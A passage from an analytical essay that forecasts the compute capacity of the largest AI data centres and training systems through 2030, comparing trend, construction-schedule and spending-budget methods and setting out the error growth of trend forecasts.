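| Date | Smooth curve | Schedule | Largest site on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2026** | 0.9 | 1.1 | Colossus 2 |
| **January 2027** | 1.6 | 1.1 | Colossus 2 |
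| **July 2027** | 2.9 | 1.1 | Colossus 2 |
| **October 2027** | 3.9 | 2.0 | Goodnight (Google) |
| **Mid-November 2027** | 4.5 | 3.5 | QTS Cedar Rapids |
| **January 2028** | 5.2 | 3.7 | Hyperion (Meta) |

The curve is 20% too low in July 2026 and 2.6 times too high a year later. Colossus 2's growth to 1.5 million narrows the July 2027 gap to a factor of 1.9, but 1.5 million is still below the curve's 90% interval of about 2.1 to 4.0 million. No one is due to finish a data centre as large as the curve predicts by then.

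The standstill could also mislead people who estimate the growth rate from recent data. If Colossus 2 stays at 1.5 million, the record will have grown by less than 40% in the year to July 2027, and many people will probably announce the end of scaling. If Hyperion then opens on time, the record will grow about 2.5x in the next six months, equivalent to 6x a year, but neither figure is a good guide to the following year.

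A schedule can also be wrong. For sites that hold the record, Epoch AI expects its opening dates to be accurate to within three months, and its size estimates to within a factor of 1.3, about 80% of the time. A three-month delay matters little on a smooth curve, but if Cedar Rapids and Hyperion each opened three months late, the record in January 2028 would be 2.0 million H100-equivalents instead of 3.7 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026, which turned out to be closer to the actual size than the later estimate of 1.1 million.

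The known sites do not support a 13.6x step by mid-2028. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028. If it holds as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as Hyperion, it will have about 5 million, or 5×10^21 FLOP/s, which would be a step of less than 5x from mid-2026. The site's size also fits Nesov's own suspicion that 2-gigawatt sites were more likely than 5-gigawatt ones in 2028.

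Planned power is also below trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has grown 2.3x a year, doubling every ten months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do about 1.4x as much computation per watt each year. The largest site in November 2026 had 1,037 megawatts, so the trend would reach about 3,600 megawatts by May 2028, well above the plan for Fairwater Wisconsin.

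A developer could exceed all of these figures by training one model across several sites, so 5×10^21 is a forecast for the largest site and only a rough one for the largest training system. Three such sites would be enough to reach Nesov's figure.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far trend forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

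y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average change per year and n(t) is that year's random shock, whose standard deviation is K. With an ordinary fitted line, a bad year has no effect on later years, because the forecaster expects the cost to return to the line. In a random walk the loss is permanent. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and extends the average rate of the past m years. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is

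K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from estimating the growth rate with only m years of data. The second term grows faster, and the two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, error in the estimated growth rate adds more uncertainty than new shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. Like Nagy and colleagues, they used hindcasts. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. They could match the data by assuming that 63% of each year's shock recurs the next year.

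The table applies this version of the model to transistor cost, for which K was 0.24. About two thirds of outcomes should fall within the listed factor of the forecast, above or below.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| **2** | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| **4** | 2.3x | 2.0x |
| **10** | 5.5x | 3.7x |

These hindcasts are good evidence that cost trends are useful for forecasting several years ahead. They slightly overstate the accuracy of such forecasts, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also tended to be a little slower than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years.

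Averaging in a forecast from Wright's law gives little protection against these errors, because the two laws usually miss in the same direction.

The same formula gives a rough range for the largest training system. With four years of data and the volatility of memory chips (K = 0.38), the trend forecast becomes 6×10^21 to 3×10^22 FLOP/s in 2028 and 5×10^22 to 7×10^23 in 2030. The largest site planned for 2028 is just below the range for that year, and the budget forecast for 2030 is below the 2030 range.

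These ranges are probably too narrow. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, and training systems have grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. But widening the ranges would not fix the main problem, which is that the formula uses only past growth. It allows for surprises as large as those in the historical record, including some breaks in trend, but ignores the forecaster's knowledge that the next system on the trend line would cost up to $1 trillion.

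The model is also better suited to costs than to the record for a single system. Farmer and Lafond found that a year of slow progress tends to be followed by another. When hardware arrives in large steps, a year without progress may instead mean that the next step is closer.

### The lead time and beyond

For dates within the construction lead time, a forecaster should use the schedule. The largest data centres take about two years to build, so most of what will be running in mid-2028 should already be visible in permits and satellite images. Those sites can easily be late, but a new one cannot be built in a few months. Epoch AI reviewed every site that might take the record and concluded that growth was unlikely to exceed the current trend through 2028.

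The main exception is expanding an existing site, which can be faster, as Colossus 2 showed. Epoch AI's records also covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, though its researchers look for the largest sites first.

Further ahead, there is no list of sites to consult, so a forecaster might try to combine forecasts of the components instead. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* did this for price-performance up to 2045. He expected computing speed per area of silicon to grow 1.25x a year and silicon area per dollar to grow 1.1x, which together give about 1.4x. Nesov objected that nobody could reconstruct the trend from such details so far in advance, and that "only the abstract trend itself has anchor nature".

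He reasoned that much of Moore's law probably consists of gains that looked like one-offs at the time. Forecasters can see which current gains are about to run out, but not what will replace them. If they subtract the expiring gains without adding any replacements, their forecasts will be too low. IBM's scientists made this kind of mistake when they twice predicted that Moore's law had ten years left.

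Recent chips give some support to Nesov's argument. Nesov had expected transistor density to grow 1.1x to 1.2x a year, but TSMC's published plans imply only 1.07x to 1.09x. The price-performance of AI chips has still grown by close to 1.4x a year, helped by packaging and shorter number formats. But the same pattern would appear shortly before a slowdown if these were the last available substitutes for density growth. The roadmap's planners kept basing their forecasts on clock speed for too long.

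The argument also applies to only one of the two trends. Price-performance has improved for decades, under many technologies. The growth of 3.55x a year in training systems is based on three systems, and it can't last long, because most of it comes from spending. If the cost of the largest system kept rising 2.35x a year from $140 billion in 2028, it would exceed the world's annual output by 2036.

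Forecasts based on trends in training compute have still had some success over a few years. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with Epoch AI's director, Filan recalled a story that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in about 2021, in which the largest model of 2024 took 5×10^25 FLOP to train. This matches Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, although Sevilla said the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five. One good guess is also weak evidence, since people tend to remember the guesses that came true.

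Sevilla suggested two reasons why developers increase their spending so steadily. They learn how to run large training jobs by scaling up gradually, and an expensive run gets cheaper if they wait for better methods and chips. These reasons help explain why no developer has jumped far ahead of the trend, but they wouldn't stop a developer from falling behind it when the money runs out.

The budget method is therefore the most useful for forecasts about two to five years ahead, provided that the forecaster tries several budgets. Financing seems unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth, as Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 from a study of Anthropic. But in June Epoch had found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If spending continues to grow faster than cash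 flow, the companies will increasingly depend on borrowing to fund it.

For 2028, combining the methods gives a lower forecast than any of them gives alone. The planned sites suggest about 5×10^21 FLOP/s in mid-2028. From there, flat spending would lead to 1×10^22 in 2030, and growth at the full trend rate would lead to 6×10^22. If the $140 billion system arrives in 2030 instead of 2028, it will have about 2.4×10^22. A central forecast of 2×10^22 to 3×10^22 for 2030 therefore seems reasonable. This forecast is close to the original budget forecast but assumes that the money arrives two years later.

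For forecasts beyond about five years, the best starting point is price-performance growth of 1.4x a year, combined with a wide range for spending growth around Nesov's guess of 1.1x a year.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Compute forecasts can affect how much compute companies build. A memory maker that expects AI chip sales to triple may build a new factory, which makes it possible for sales to triple. Forecasts can also reduce construction, because lenders who believe that spending will stop growing in 2029 may refuse to finance a site due to open in 2028.

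In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that compute-based models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. They also consider capital investment a useful signal because investors risk their own money. But if the investors got their expectations from the same models, their investment is not independent evidence that the models are right.

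How long a forecast can keep growth high depends on how much weight companies give it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies would double their computing power every year without forecasts, but that they set their growth halfway (in logarithms) between that rate and the latest published forecast. A forecast of 3.55x then produces growth of 2.7x. If forecasters publish 2.7x as the new trend, growth is 2.3x the next year and 2.1x the year after. After three years, companies have about 1.6 times as much computing power as they would have had without forecasts, but growth is nearly back to 2x. A forecast can sustain a higher rate indefinitely only if companies follow the forecast alone.

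The chip industry planned around Moore's law for decades, so self-fulfilling expectations could also have made trend forecasts of chips look more accurate than they otherwise would have. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts provide a rough check, because most of the technologies they cover had nothing like the semiconductor roadmap. The same error formula worked reasonably well for all the technologies together, so trends do not need a shared timetable to be predictable.

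A timetable might still make progress steadier. The general relation between speed of improvement and volatility in Farmer and Lafond's data predicts a volatility, K, of about 0.40 for transistors, but the actual value was only 0.24. Memory chips had a K of 0.38, almost exactly as predicted, even though the roadmap defined its generations by memory chips. Hard disks were steadier than predicted, with a K of 0.32 instead of 0.46. These results are too mixed to credit the roadmap with steadier progress, and they are based on costs, which also change with shortages and gluts.

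### Observations that would separate the views

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which observations would make them change their assumptions. For the three forecasting methods, planners can make some of these observations soon.

| Date | What to check | Trend | Schedule | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2027** | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | 2.9 million | 1.5 million | No separate forecast |
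| **January 2028** | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | 5.2 million | 3.7 million | No separate forecast |
| **May 2028** | Largest site (power) | 3.6 gigawatts | 2.3 gigawatts | No separate forecast |
| **Mid-2030** | Largest training system (FLOP/s) | 1.7×10^23 | No step announced | 2.9×10^22 |

If one method forecasts correctly, that would not prove the corresponding view of what causes progress. The schedule could be right in July 2027 whether companies had followed a shared timetable or built as fast as they could. The next table therefore lists cases in which only one input changes.

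| By when | Observation | View it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| **End of 2028** | TSMC's A14 process and its rivals' equivalents all run into the same obstacle, while research budgets keep growing | Technology |
| **End of 2028** | Nvidia brings forward the date of its Feynman chips, and suppliers meet the new date without a matching rise in spending | Expectations |
| **About 2032** | Spending levels off around 2029, and price-performance growth then falls well below 1.4x a year | Spending |
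| **About 2032** | Spending levels off around 2029, but price-performance keeps improving 1.4x a year | Technology, or expectations if the published timetables also stayed the same |

The last two need several years because of the lag between research and products.

A largest system of about 3×10^22 FLOP/s in 2030 would also be ambiguous, because it would fit both a capped budget and the slow end of Epoch AI's trend. The cost of successive systems would help to distinguish the two. Under a cap, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in both 2028 and 2030, whereas on the slow trend its cost would rise from about $70 billion to about $180 billion.
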